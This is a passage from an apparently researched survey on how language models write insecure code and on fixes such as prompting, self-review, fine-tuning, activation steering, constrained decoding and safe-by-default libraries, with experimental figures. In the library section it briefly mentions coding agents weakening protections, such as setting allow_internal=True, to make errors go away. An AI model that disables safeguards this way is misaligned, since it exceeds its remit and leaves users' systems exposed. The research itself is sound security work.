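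The gains are smaller on benchmarks that run the code. Across six open-weight models, the share of CWEval tasks solved rose from 50% with no security instructions to 62% with a general request for secure code and 70% with BRACE. Gemma 4 31B also wrote whole web backends for BaxBench. The share of its working backends that were insecure fell from 49% to 42% with a general request and to 32% with BRACE, while the share of backends that worked fell from 66% to 62%.

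### Hints to agents in large projects

The same idea helped much less in SusVibes, where agents add features to existing projects. Zhao and colleagues ran SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet on the 186 tasks under three sets of instructions, each with a general security reminder. One set also told the agent to first choose the relevant weaknesses from a list, and another gave it the actual weakness type.

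| Added to the general reminder | Works | Works and is secure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 106 | 22 | 79% |
| The agent chooses the weaknesses | 93 | 27 | 71% |
| The actual weakness type | 103 | 28 | 73% |

The paper describes both strategies as lowering functional success by about seven percentage points, but the loss was that large only when the agent chose the weaknesses itself. When the agent was given the actual weakness type, the loss was 1.6 points, or three tasks. That loss could easily be due to chance, and so could the gain of five or six secure solutions.

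An agent that chooses which weaknesses to guard against can lose functionality in several ways. The agent selected an average of 7.2 types of weakness per task, although a typical task had only one. Each unnecessary defence adds code that can reject valid input or change behaviour that another part of the project relies on. Even a relevant defence can cause a functional test to fail, as when an address check blocks a test server on the same machine. The agent also had the extra work of reading the whole list and saving its choices in a file. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it may have concentrated on security and overlooked functional requirements or unusual cases.

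The agent often listed the right weakness and still wrote code that contained it. Its list included the actual weakness for about 56% of the working solutions that were insecure, compared with 67% of those that were secure.

One of the tasks suggests why a hint can be enough for a short program but not for a large project. The agent had to write a password-checking function for the web framework Django. Its version returned immediately for accounts without a usable password, while the original fix performs a dummy check that takes as long as a real one. Without that delay, an attacker can learn which usernames exist by measuring response times. A hint about timing would help, but the agent would still have to work out how the login page uses the function and which of its branches is too fast. In the short tasks used to test BRACE, the dangerous operation is usually easy to spot.

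### Searching for better instructions

*SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each request. It first collects tasks on which the model fails. A language model turns CWE entries into ordinary coding tasks that don't mention vulnerabilities. The model under test then writes code for each task, and the method keeps the tasks where the static analyser Semgrep finds a flaw in the code.

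The next stage produces more such tasks. Let $p(x)$ be the share of answers to task $x$ that Semgrep flags. A language model rewrites $x$ as a different task $x'$ that uses the same techniques, and the search moves to $x'$ with probability

$$\min\left(1,\frac{p(x')}{p(x)}\right).$$

From a task with a 60% failure rate, the search always moves to a task with a higher rate, and it moves to one with a 30% rate half the time. It therefore stays mostly among tasks that cause flaws but keeps reaching new ones. Repeatedly rewording the original tasks found fewer tasks that cause flaws.

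In the last stage, the model answers these tasks under a candidate system prompt. Another model reads Semgrep's findings, including the line numbers, and revises the prompt. The best prompts advance to the next round. Einstein and colleagues put the average cost at about 150 dollars per model.

The finished prompts reduced the rate of flawed code by up to 48%, with little change in how often the code passed its tests. On 203 tasks from real sessions with coding agents, which the search had not used, the share of programs that passed their tests and had no flaw rose by up to 13.5%.

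The comparison with simpler prompts is less convincing. One baseline, called "secure", asks for production code with debugging turned off and doesn't mention security. The strongest baseline asks for secure code and warns that a static analyser will look for CWE weaknesses. Models given that prompt still wrote flawed code 23% of the time, but on tasks that the researchers had selected because they cause flaws. Semgrep also supplied the feedback and the final score, so the prompts may partly teach models to avoid what Semgrep detects. Almost every type of weakness became less common, except code injection and missing authentication. A missing login check is a typical example of a flaw that doesn't stop a program from working.

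A side result supports the thesis. Tasks with mentions of vulnerabilities removed led to flawed code more often than tasks written directly from CWE descriptions. Einstein and colleagues suggest that safety training has made models respond more cautiously to requests that sound malicious. But a description that mentions a vulnerability also states a security requirement, which alone could explain the difference.

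### Whether models recognise their own flaws

Chen and colleagues' paper on Codex defined a misaligned model as one that can produce the better output but doesn't. Asking a model to review its own code seems a natural way to find such cases. In *Broken by Default*, the models flagged 70 of 89 vulnerable programs they had written (78.7%). Mistral Large flagged all 17 of its programs.

Xu and colleagues provide such a control, although with different models and code. They asked three general-purpose models to classify 400 vulnerable and 400 safe programs. The models flagged 88% to 91% of the vulnerable programs, but also 62% to 76% of the safe ones. GPT-5.5 flagged 365 vulnerable programs and 305 safe ones, so a warning from it raised the probability of a flaw from 50% to only 54%. Some programs labelled safe may have had other flaws, so some of the warnings about them may have been correct.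 Even so, a detection rate of 79% may reflect a tendency to flag code in general more than an ability to recognise flaws.

*Broken by Default* contrasts the 78.7% with a flaw rate of 55.8% and concludes that models know about flaws they nevertheless write. But the 78.7% is the share of flawed programs that the models flagged, while the 55.8% is the share of all programs that had a flaw. The figures also come from different experiments, one with 89 programs by five models and the other with 3,500 programs by seven models. To measure how much a model's own review improves its code, researchers would need to let the model revise the code and count the flaws before and after.

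### Rounds of review

In one such experiment, shown in the fourth row of the table on BRACE, each model wrote a draft, reviewed it and described a repair, then rewrote the program in a fresh conversation. The share of safe programs rose from 18% to 55%, so self-review helped much more than a general request. But a model can't repair a risk that its review misses, and BRACE did better than self-review in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language.

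Datta, Aljohani and Do (2025), in *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion*, tested three rounds of revision with five open-weight models and 1,404 prompts. The share of secure programs rose from 70.7% to 79.4%. The first round added 6.0 percentage points, the second 1.7 and the third 1.0. In the later rounds, between 1% and 2% of programs became insecure again.

Each round gave the model a static analyser's findings, so this wasn't pure self-review, and the same analyser scored the result. The share of answers counted as insecure fell from 29.3% to 20.6% after three rounds in which the prompt named the weakness, which is a modest improvement with that much help. Part of the remaining 20.6% isn't a security problem, since Datta and colleagues also counted incomplete programs and answers without code as insecure.

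### Reasoning before the answer

A model that reasons at length could review its plan before writing any code. In Veracode's 2026 data, reasoning models passed 56% of security tests and other models 51%. This is weak evidence that reasoning itself helps, because reasoning models also tend to be newer and larger. Neither these figures nor Veracode's averages by model size are consistent with its overall average of 56%.

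Zhao and colleagues argue that training for reasoning has improved functional correctness far more than security. With SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro solved twice as many SusVibes tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro. But on the tasks that all four tested models solved, its code was secure 21% of the time, compared with 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models reason, so this comparison between generations can't isolate the effect of reasoning. It also rests on very few tasks, because Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 24 to 37 of the 186, depending on the agent software. Running one model on the same tasks with and without reasoning would be a better test.

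### Changes that shouldn't matter

Even a typing error can change whether code is secure. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) made small random changes to CWEval prompts, such as replacing one letter or swapping a token for a similar one. When asked to unpack an archive, DeepSeek-Coder originally wrote a program that checked that no file would end up outside the intended folder. When the researchers changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" in the task description, the model left out the check.

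The study used a temperature of zero, at which repeating an unchanged prompt almost always gave the same result, so randomness in decoding can't explain why altered prompts gave different results. Most alterations had no effect. Those that did made the code worse more often than better, particularly for the two weaker of the three main models. Because the alterations were random errors, the study doesn't show how models respond to a careful paraphrase.

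A typo can probably remove the check because the model finds the checked and unchecked versions almost equally likely. If the first token of the checked version has a probability of 51% and the first token of the unchecked version has 49%, greedy decoding will always write the check, until a tiny shift in the probabilities reverses their order. The model can clearly write the defence in these cases, because it did so before the typo was added.

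Sternfeld and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict the outcome from the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written any code. Given one passing and one failing case, the classifiers ranked them correctly about 75% of the time for missing input checks and 67% for flaws that come from a single bad choice, such as a weak algorithm.

This sensitivity also affects how to read the comparisons of neutral and security prompts. In *Broken by Default*, each model wrote one program per prompt at temperature zero, and the security instructions removed ten of 162 flaws. Adding an irrelevant sentence might have changed as many programs. The other studies lack a control like the randomly chosen weaknesses in the BRACE experiment.

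### Unused knowledge and missing knowledge

If a model writes a defence when the prompt doesn't explain how, it had already learned how to write one. By this standard, most flaws in short programs with a well-known weakness occur because the model didn't use what it had learned. Naming the weakness was usually enough for models with as few as 4 billion parameters, and a general request for secure code was usually enough for commercial models. The tendency to default to the most probable completion explains these failures well.

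Small models seem able to write a defence but not to recognise when it is needed. In the BRACE experiments, the selector was Gemma 4 31B, which is larger than the four models that wrote the code. It included the exact weakness among its first three suggestions for 58% of CWEval tasks, compared with 33% for Qwen3 8B and 9% for Gemma 3 4B. Suggesting a similar weakness may not be enough. Xu and colleagues mention that a selector can confuse SSRF with open redirect, a weakness in which a site forwards visitors to an address chosen by an attacker, and the advice for one doesn't fully prevent the other.

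SusVibes shows another kind of failure. Claude 4 Sonnet can surely describe cross-site scripting, but 73% of its working solutions were still insecure when the prompt named the weakness type. It probably failed to identify details of the project, such as where untrusted data enters and which function has to check it, and a general security requirement in the prompt doesn't supply those details.

Memory allocation in *Broken by Default* is harder to classify. The instructions asked for overflow guards and the flaws remained, which suggests that the models couldn't write the guards reliably. But the paper doesn't report how often its analyser flags code that already has a guard, and someone would have to read the remaining programs to find out.

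## Changing the default through training, decoding and tools

A security instruction protects only the users who think to write one. Developers can instead try to make secure code the default completion. They can retrain the model, alter its internal activations or its decoding, or change the libraries and commands it uses. Several of these methods appear to improve security substantially, but in some early experiments many of the programs counted as secure no longer did what they were meant to do.

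### Secure programs that no longer work

SVEN, which Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev introduced in 2023, places a short series of trained vectors, called a prefix, before the prompt without changing the model's own parameters. Training on pairs of vulnerable and repaired code adjusts the prefix so that the model is more likely to generate code like the repaired examples. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) reports that this raised the share of secure programs from 59% to 92% for CodeGen-2.7B, a small model of that period.

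At the time, most researchers measured security on one set of tasks and functional correctness on another. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) measured both on the same programs. It tested SVEN and three other methods. SafeCoder fine-tunes a model on vulnerable and repaired code, CodeGuard+ changes the decoding, and PromSec keeps revising the prompt until a scanner finds no flaw. The table shows PromSec's results on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks with unit tests. Bandit and Bearer are static analysers.

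| Share of programs | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 with PromSec | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with PromSec |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bandit finds no flaw | 75% | 85% | 75% | 75% |
| Bearer finds no flaw | 64% | 73% | 64% | 69% |
| Passes all unit tests | 51% | 32% | 60% | 46% |
| Passes, and no scanner finds a flaw | 32% | 24% | 38% | 36% |

PromSec made GPT-3.5's code safer as measured by scanners alone, but it broke so many programs that fewer both worked and had no detected flaw than without PromSec.

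Dai and colleagues then read programs by DeepSeek-Coder in which a method had turned insecure working code into secure broken code. In 60% to 92% of these cases, depending on the method, the model had left out the code that contained the flaw. One CodeGuard+ program consisted of import lines and the first line of the function. The methods also broke programs that had been secure from the start. With Mistral 7B, CodeGuard+ broke 9% of these programs and SafeCoder broke 84%. Some of them might have failed on a second attempt without any method, but that can't explain the 75-point difference between the two methods.

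Earlier studies missed part of the problem because they relied mainly on CodeQL, a scanner that found no flaw in nearly 100% of the BigCodeBench programs, even before anyone applied a security method. In a hand-checked sample of 42 programs, 21 had a flaw. CodeQL found two of them and Bearer, another scanner, found nine. One language model found 20 but also flagged 18 of the 21 safe programs, and another found all 21 but also flagged every safe program.

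The four methods may still be useful despite these results. SVEN's training data covers nine types of weakness, so SVEN may help with those even if it does badly on general Python tasks. For two of the five open models, CodeGuard+ increased the share of BigCodeBench programs that were both working and secure. GPT-4o solved only 9% of a second set of tasks even without a security method, which left little room to measure any improvement.

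### Training a model on its own mistakes

Training on real repairs has another difficulty, which is that they are scarce. SafeCoder's developers collected only 465 examples from 145 million commits. Xu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PROSEC*, describe a method, ProSec, that creates its own examples:

1. A language model combines an ordinary coding task with a weakness from the CWE catalogue, which gives a new task where that weakness is likely to appear.
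2. The model that will be trained answers the new task several times, and a static analyser picks out the flawed programs.
3. The same model receives each flawed program with a description of the flaw, and repairs it. The analyser keeps the repairs in which it finds nothing.
4. Training makes the repaired program more probable relative to the flawed one.

A second kind of pair teaches the model when to leave the defence out. The prompt is the original, ordinary task, the preferred answer is the model's normal code, and the rejected answer is the repaired program from the risky task. For the URL fetcher, the first kind of pair would favour the endpoint with the address check, while the second would favour a plain `requests.get` in a script that downloads one fixed file, for example.

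For a prompt $x$, a preferred program $y_w$ and a rejected program $y_l$, training minimises

$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The length $|y|$ is the number of tokens, $\beta$ sets the scale, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the preferred program's score should exceed the other's. Dividing by length keeps a repair from scoring lower merely because it is longer. The formula has no penalty for moving away from the original model, so training relies on the ordinary pairs to preserve the model's other abilities.

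ProSec reduced the share of flawed programs from 51% to 33% for Phi-3-mini and from 52% to 26% for CodeLlama-7B. Both models also did slightly better on two sets of ordinary coding tasks. Training on SafeCoder's real repairs reduced the flawed share less, to 45% and 40% respectively.

The balance between the two kinds of pair affected both security and programming ability. In a smaller test by Xu, Su and colleagues, 41% of the model's programs had a flaw before training, and it solved 43% of ordinary tasks. Training with only a tenth of the ordinary pairs cut the flawed share to 6%, but the model then solved only 15% of the tasks. With seven tenths of the pairs, 26% of programs had a flaw and the model solved 45% of the tasks, so choosing by security score alone would have favoured the model that solved far fewer tasks.

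The evaluation of even the better-balanced models has the problem that Dai and colleagues identified, because the functional tests used different tasks from the security tests. Static analysis also selected the training pairs as well as grading the result. Still, the method works only because the model can repair its own code when given a description of the flaw, which agrees with the evidence from prompts that naming the flaw is often enough.

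### Retraining a small part of the model

Thang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GoodVibe*, try to find the part of a model that matters most for security and train only that. They first have the model label programs as secure or insecure. They then calculate how strongly each neuron affects the error in those labels. (A neuron here is one output of a layer, calculated from one row of a weight matrix.) If $\theta_i$ stands for the parameters of neuron $i$ and $\mathcal{L}$ for the labelling error, its score is

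$$S_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_i}\right|\right],$$

the average size of the effect that a small change in those parameters would have. GoodVibe trains the 50 highest-scoring neurons in each layer on secure programs and freezes everything else. Neurons with similar profiles share one update. For six open models, training therefore adjusts an average of 1.9 million numbers, compared with 9 billion when it adjusts the whole model.

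A language model judged whether the resulting code was secure, and the size of the gain depended on which model was the judge. The first row is for the judge used in the main experiments, a very small model that the researchers fine-tuned for this task.

| Judge | Secure C++ programs | Secure Java programs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 33% → 88% | 57% → 78% |
| Qwen3 14B | 35% → 88% | 59% → 76% |
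| GPT-5.2 | 46% → 76% | 67% → 71% |

With GPT-5.2, by far the most capable of the three, the gain was about half as large in C++ and a quarter as large in Java. In Java, adding "write code in a secure manner" to the prompt worked almost as well as training, raising the untrained models from 59% to 75%. In C++, it raised them only to 52%.

The idea of a small set of "security neurons" has limited support. When Thang and colleagues trained randomly chosen neurons instead, the secure share was 24% lower in C++, so more than half of the improvement over the untrained models remained. Much of the gain seems to come from training on secure examples, regardless of which neurons are trained.

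The models' scores on four general tests fell by about 1% on average, but these tests did not cover the programs the judges graded. One of the graded tasks, like some used to test BRACE, is to write an unsafe copy with `strcpy`, so a secure answer has to depart from the request.

### Fine-tuning compared with prompting

The fairest way to test training is to compare it with a good prompt, since prompting takes almost no effort. In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) had five models complete ten partly written programs in each of four languages. They could fine-tune only four of the models, because OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning for GPT-5. The table gives the lowest and highest average for any model.

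| Method | Fall in the number of programs with a flaw |
|---|---:|
| Show the model insecure code to avoid | 4–23% |
| Add a security checklist | 28–43% |
| Have the model write its own security prompt | 40–54% |
| Fine-tune on secure code | 63–68% |

The comparison heavily favours fine-tuning, which looks clearly best, because the 54 training examples for each language included secure completions of the same ten programs that the researchers used for testing. The experiment shows that a model can learn secure answers to known tasks, but not that training on SQL queries and file uploads would teach it to add an address check to a URL fetcher.

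Fine-tuning removed every SQL injection, which is fixed by replacing an unsafe query with a safe one. It was much less successful with missing input validation and missing limits on the number of requests, because fixing those requires extra code. Some of the added checks also created new flaws, as when several models validated input with regular expressions that an attacker could make slow enough to block the server.

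Prompts also sometimes made the programs fail more functional tests. In Go, DeepSeek R1 32B's pass rate fell from 67% to 48% when the model followed the security prompt it had written. In JavaScript, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 97% to 77% when the prompt showed it insecure code to avoid. The pass rate fell only slightly for some other combinations of model, prompt and language, and it rose for some in Java.

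### Steering a model while it writes

When a model gives the wrong answer about a program's security, its activations (the numbers it calculates at each layer as it processes text) may still contain the right one. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) tested this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take the activations as input. It used equal numbers of vulnerable and repaired programs, so guessing would be right half the time. Three Qwen2.5-Coder models were right 40% to 51% of the time when asked directly, while probes trained on their activations were right 69% to 82% of the time.

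The researchers then used the activations to change what the models wrote. In the simplest version, the correction for a type of weakness is the average activation for secure code minus the average for vulnerable code:

$$\Delta s=\bar{s}_{\text{secure}}-\bar{s}_{\text{vulnerable}}.$$

If the averages were $(2,1)$ and $(1,3)$, the correction would be $(1,-2)$, although real activations have thousands of components. Before each new token, the probes check the current activations. If one detects a risk, the software adds the correction for that weakness. The correction shrinks as the program gets longer, because repeatedly adding it at full strength damages the text. Without this decay, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on HumanEval fell from 80% to 70%.

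With the decay, the share of that model's programs in which CodeQL found no flaw rose from 77% to 86%, and its HumanEval score did not fall. The gains for the 3-billion and 14-billion models were only about one percentage point. Both criticisms from Dai and colleagues apply here, because CodeQL was the only scanner and HumanEval tests whether code works on different tasks from the ones scanned for flaws.

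The probes are reasonable evidence that models contain more information about flaws than appears in their answers. The evidence that the corrections use that information is weaker. If they did, reversing them should make the code less secure, but reversing two of the four versions made the 7-billion-parameter model's code slightly more secure. Yu and colleagues suggest that the reversed corrections for different weaknesses may partly cancel out. A probe may also respond to something that repaired code tends to contain, such as an extra condition. That would help it classify finished programs but would not help the model put a condition in the right place.

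Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPGUARD*, combine training with a change to decoding. Their method, DeepGuard, adds a small network that reads the model's last four layers and learns to score repaired code above vulnerable code. During training, it also records which tokens appear more often in the repaired examples. When the model writes, the software adjusts the logit $z_v$ of every token $v$:

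$$z'_v=z_v+(1-s)\,t_v.$$

The score $s$ runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the prompt looks secure. The value $t_v$ runs from −1 for tokens typical of vulnerable code to 1 for tokens typical of repaired code. The adjustment can therefore change the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most $e^2\approx7.4$ at a temperature of 1, and by more at lower temperatures. In one example, it made `subprocess`, a Python module that can run commands safely, more likely, and made the `f` that starts a formatted string less likely, because programmers often insert user input into such strings.

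Huang and colleagues cite the criticism by Dai and colleagues and count the programs that are both working and secure:

| Model | Unchanged | Security prompt | SVEN | SafeCoder | CodeGuard+ | DeepGuard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 70% | 62% | 70% | 53% | 71% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 62% | 70% | 61% | 67% | 70% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 57% | 59% | 61% | 52% | 76% | 69% |
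| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 69% | 65% | 68% | 58% | 76% | 70% |
| Seed-Coder 8B | 62% | 74% | 74% | 75% | 64% | 81% |

The older training methods again do much worse than their original results suggested. SVEN barely differs from the unchanged model in three rows, and SafeCoder is worse than the unchanged model in three. DeepGuard improves every model, although by less than two points for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B.

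Most of DeepGuard's gain on Seed-Coder comes from the token adjustment during decoding. With the retrained model alone, 61% of programs both worked and were secure, about the same as before training. The adjustment raised this to 81% but lowered the HumanEval score from 80% to 72%. A developer can turn it off for ordinary work, but would lose nearly all of the security gain.

A fixed bonus for certain tokens suits flaws that can be fixed by replacing an unsafe function with a safe one. It seems less suited to a missing address check, because such a check consists mostly of common tokens such as `if` and `not`. Making those tokens more probable throughout a program would not put a check in the right place.

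### Forbidding the insecure branch

Constrained decoding replaces this gentle push with a rule that the output must satisfy. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has just written `url = request.args["url"]`, and its next token is `if` 40% of the time and `return` 60% of the time. After `if`, it always checks the address and then fetches the page. After `return`, it calls `requests.get` 95% of the time, Python's built-in `urlopen` 3% of the time, and a helper function that checks the address and fetches the page 1% of the time. In the remaining 1% of cases, it returns an empty string.

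The rule is that `requests.get` must not appear before an address check. The decoder can't forbid `return`, because some programs that begin with it satisfy the rule. It can only act at the next step, where it sets the probability of `requests.get` to zero and rescales the probabilities of the other options to 60%, 20% and 20%. Another approach is to generate whole programs and discard those that break the rule.

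| Program | No rule | Rule applied at each step | Rule applied to whole programs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Checks the address, then fetches | 40% | 40% | 93% |
| `requests.get` without a check | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| `urlopen` without a check | 1.8% | 36% | 4.2% |
| Calls the safe helper | 0.6% | 12% | 1.4% |
| Returns an empty string | 0.6% | 12% | 1.4% |

Every program in the last two columns satisfies the rule. But when the decoder applies it at each step, 36% of programs are still vulnerable to SSRF through a function that the rule doesn't mention, and 12% do nothing. The model had already generated `return`, so the probability of the blocked continuations shifted to those still allowed after it. Discarding whole programs that break the rule works much better here, but takes an average of 2.3 attempts for each program kept.

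CodeGuard+, which Yanjun Fu and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes decoding to favour tokens that lead to a program that meets its constraints. It also adds matching advice to the prompt, such as to use `snprintf`, a C function that limits how much it writes. In the table above, it increased the share of programs that were both working and secure for all five models, by 2 to 19 percentage points.

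But people had to write CodeGuard+'s constraints by hand. For their own test, Dai and colleagues chose constraints by scanning what the unchanged model had written for the same task, so they already knew which flaws were likely. A user who asks for a URL fetcher doesn't provide that information. If nobody has written a rule about addresses, the decoder can't enforce one, and 59% of the programs in the example fetch without a check. Constrained decoding lets an expert write the requirement once for many users, who then don't have to state it in their prompts.

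Livshits argues for hard rules of this kind because checking code afterwards can never show that it is safe. An automated attacker may miss a flaw that a real attacker with a better model or more time could find. He adds that such rules are difficult to enforce while a model writes from left to right, because a half-written program that has not yet cleaned the user's input may still do so later. He therefore sees more promise in diffusion models, which produce a whole program together, so that software can check and correct complete functions. He expects this to be practical because most security fixes are only a line or two long and stay within one function.

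Some rules can apply everywhere. Livshits suggests automatic bounds checks on arrays, and no correct program needs to read past the end of an array. But many programs have good reasons to fetch an internal address, so software would have to decide when the address rule applies, which is no easier when the fix is short. Even an endpoint that satisfies the rule could still be open to DNS rebinding.

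### Libraries that are safe unless told otherwise

A library can make the typical program secure without any change to the model. Suppose `requests.get` refused internal addresses unless the programmer set an option such as `allow_internal=True`. The four-line endpoint would then resist the simplest SSRF attack, and even a model that had never learned about SSRF would produce code with this protection by copying the most common pattern.

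The best evidence for this comes from CWEval's YAML tasks. Most of the working Python programs were insecure, while none of the working JavaScript programs were, and JavaScript's usual YAML loader is safe by default. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, since the languages differ in other ways and the Python prompt imported the unsafe loader.

Blocking internal addresses by default in a popular library would break existing programs that fetch them, so maintainers have reason to hesitate. A coding agent could also add `allow_internal=True` when a blocked address causes an error, much as agents in deployed applications weakened other protections to fix visible errors.

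Adding a new, safer library doesn't break old code, but it helps only if the model uses it. HexaCoder, which predates GoodVibe, inserts security-oriented import lines before the model writes the rest of the program. When Thang and colleagues compared the two methods, a judge model rated 97% of HexaCoder's C++ programs and 83% of its Java programs secure, against 88% and 76% for GoodVibe. HexaCoder also fine-tunes the model, so these results don't show how much the imports contribute.

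Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues tried naming safe functions in the prompt, such as `secure_filename` for uploaded files. In a small test with three models, the total severity of the flaws fell by 70% to 73% in Python. In Java, the change ranged from a 37% fall to a 12% rise. Safe functions evidently don't help much if the rest of the program contains other flaws or the model uses them in the wrong place.

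### Giving an agent the right tool

A coding agent can run a static analyser on its own code and repair what it finds. Xu, Su and colleagues tested this with Phi-3-mini. The share of flawed programs fell from 41% to 31% with up to three repairs, 26% with up to five and 19% with up to ten. ProSec's training reached 25% without any repairs, a result that took about five rounds of repair to match and that ten rounds improved on. Each round takes time and another call to the model.

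A tool can solve the problem completely for passwords, because the model doesn't need to choose the characters. The command `openssl rand -hex 16` draws 16 random bytes and prints them as 32 characters. That gives $16\times8=128$ bits of entropy, and every possible value is equally likely. If the agent runs the command and copies the output exactly, the temperature and the wording of the prompt don't affect the password's strength.

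Telling agents to use the command may not be enough, since some agents ran it when asked to "generate" a password but wrote one themselves when asked to "suggest" one. Taking the choice away from the agent is more reliable. The software that sets up a database can create the password, save it in a secret store and give the agent only the name it is stored under. The agent writes that name in the configuration file, and the server looks up the password when it starts.
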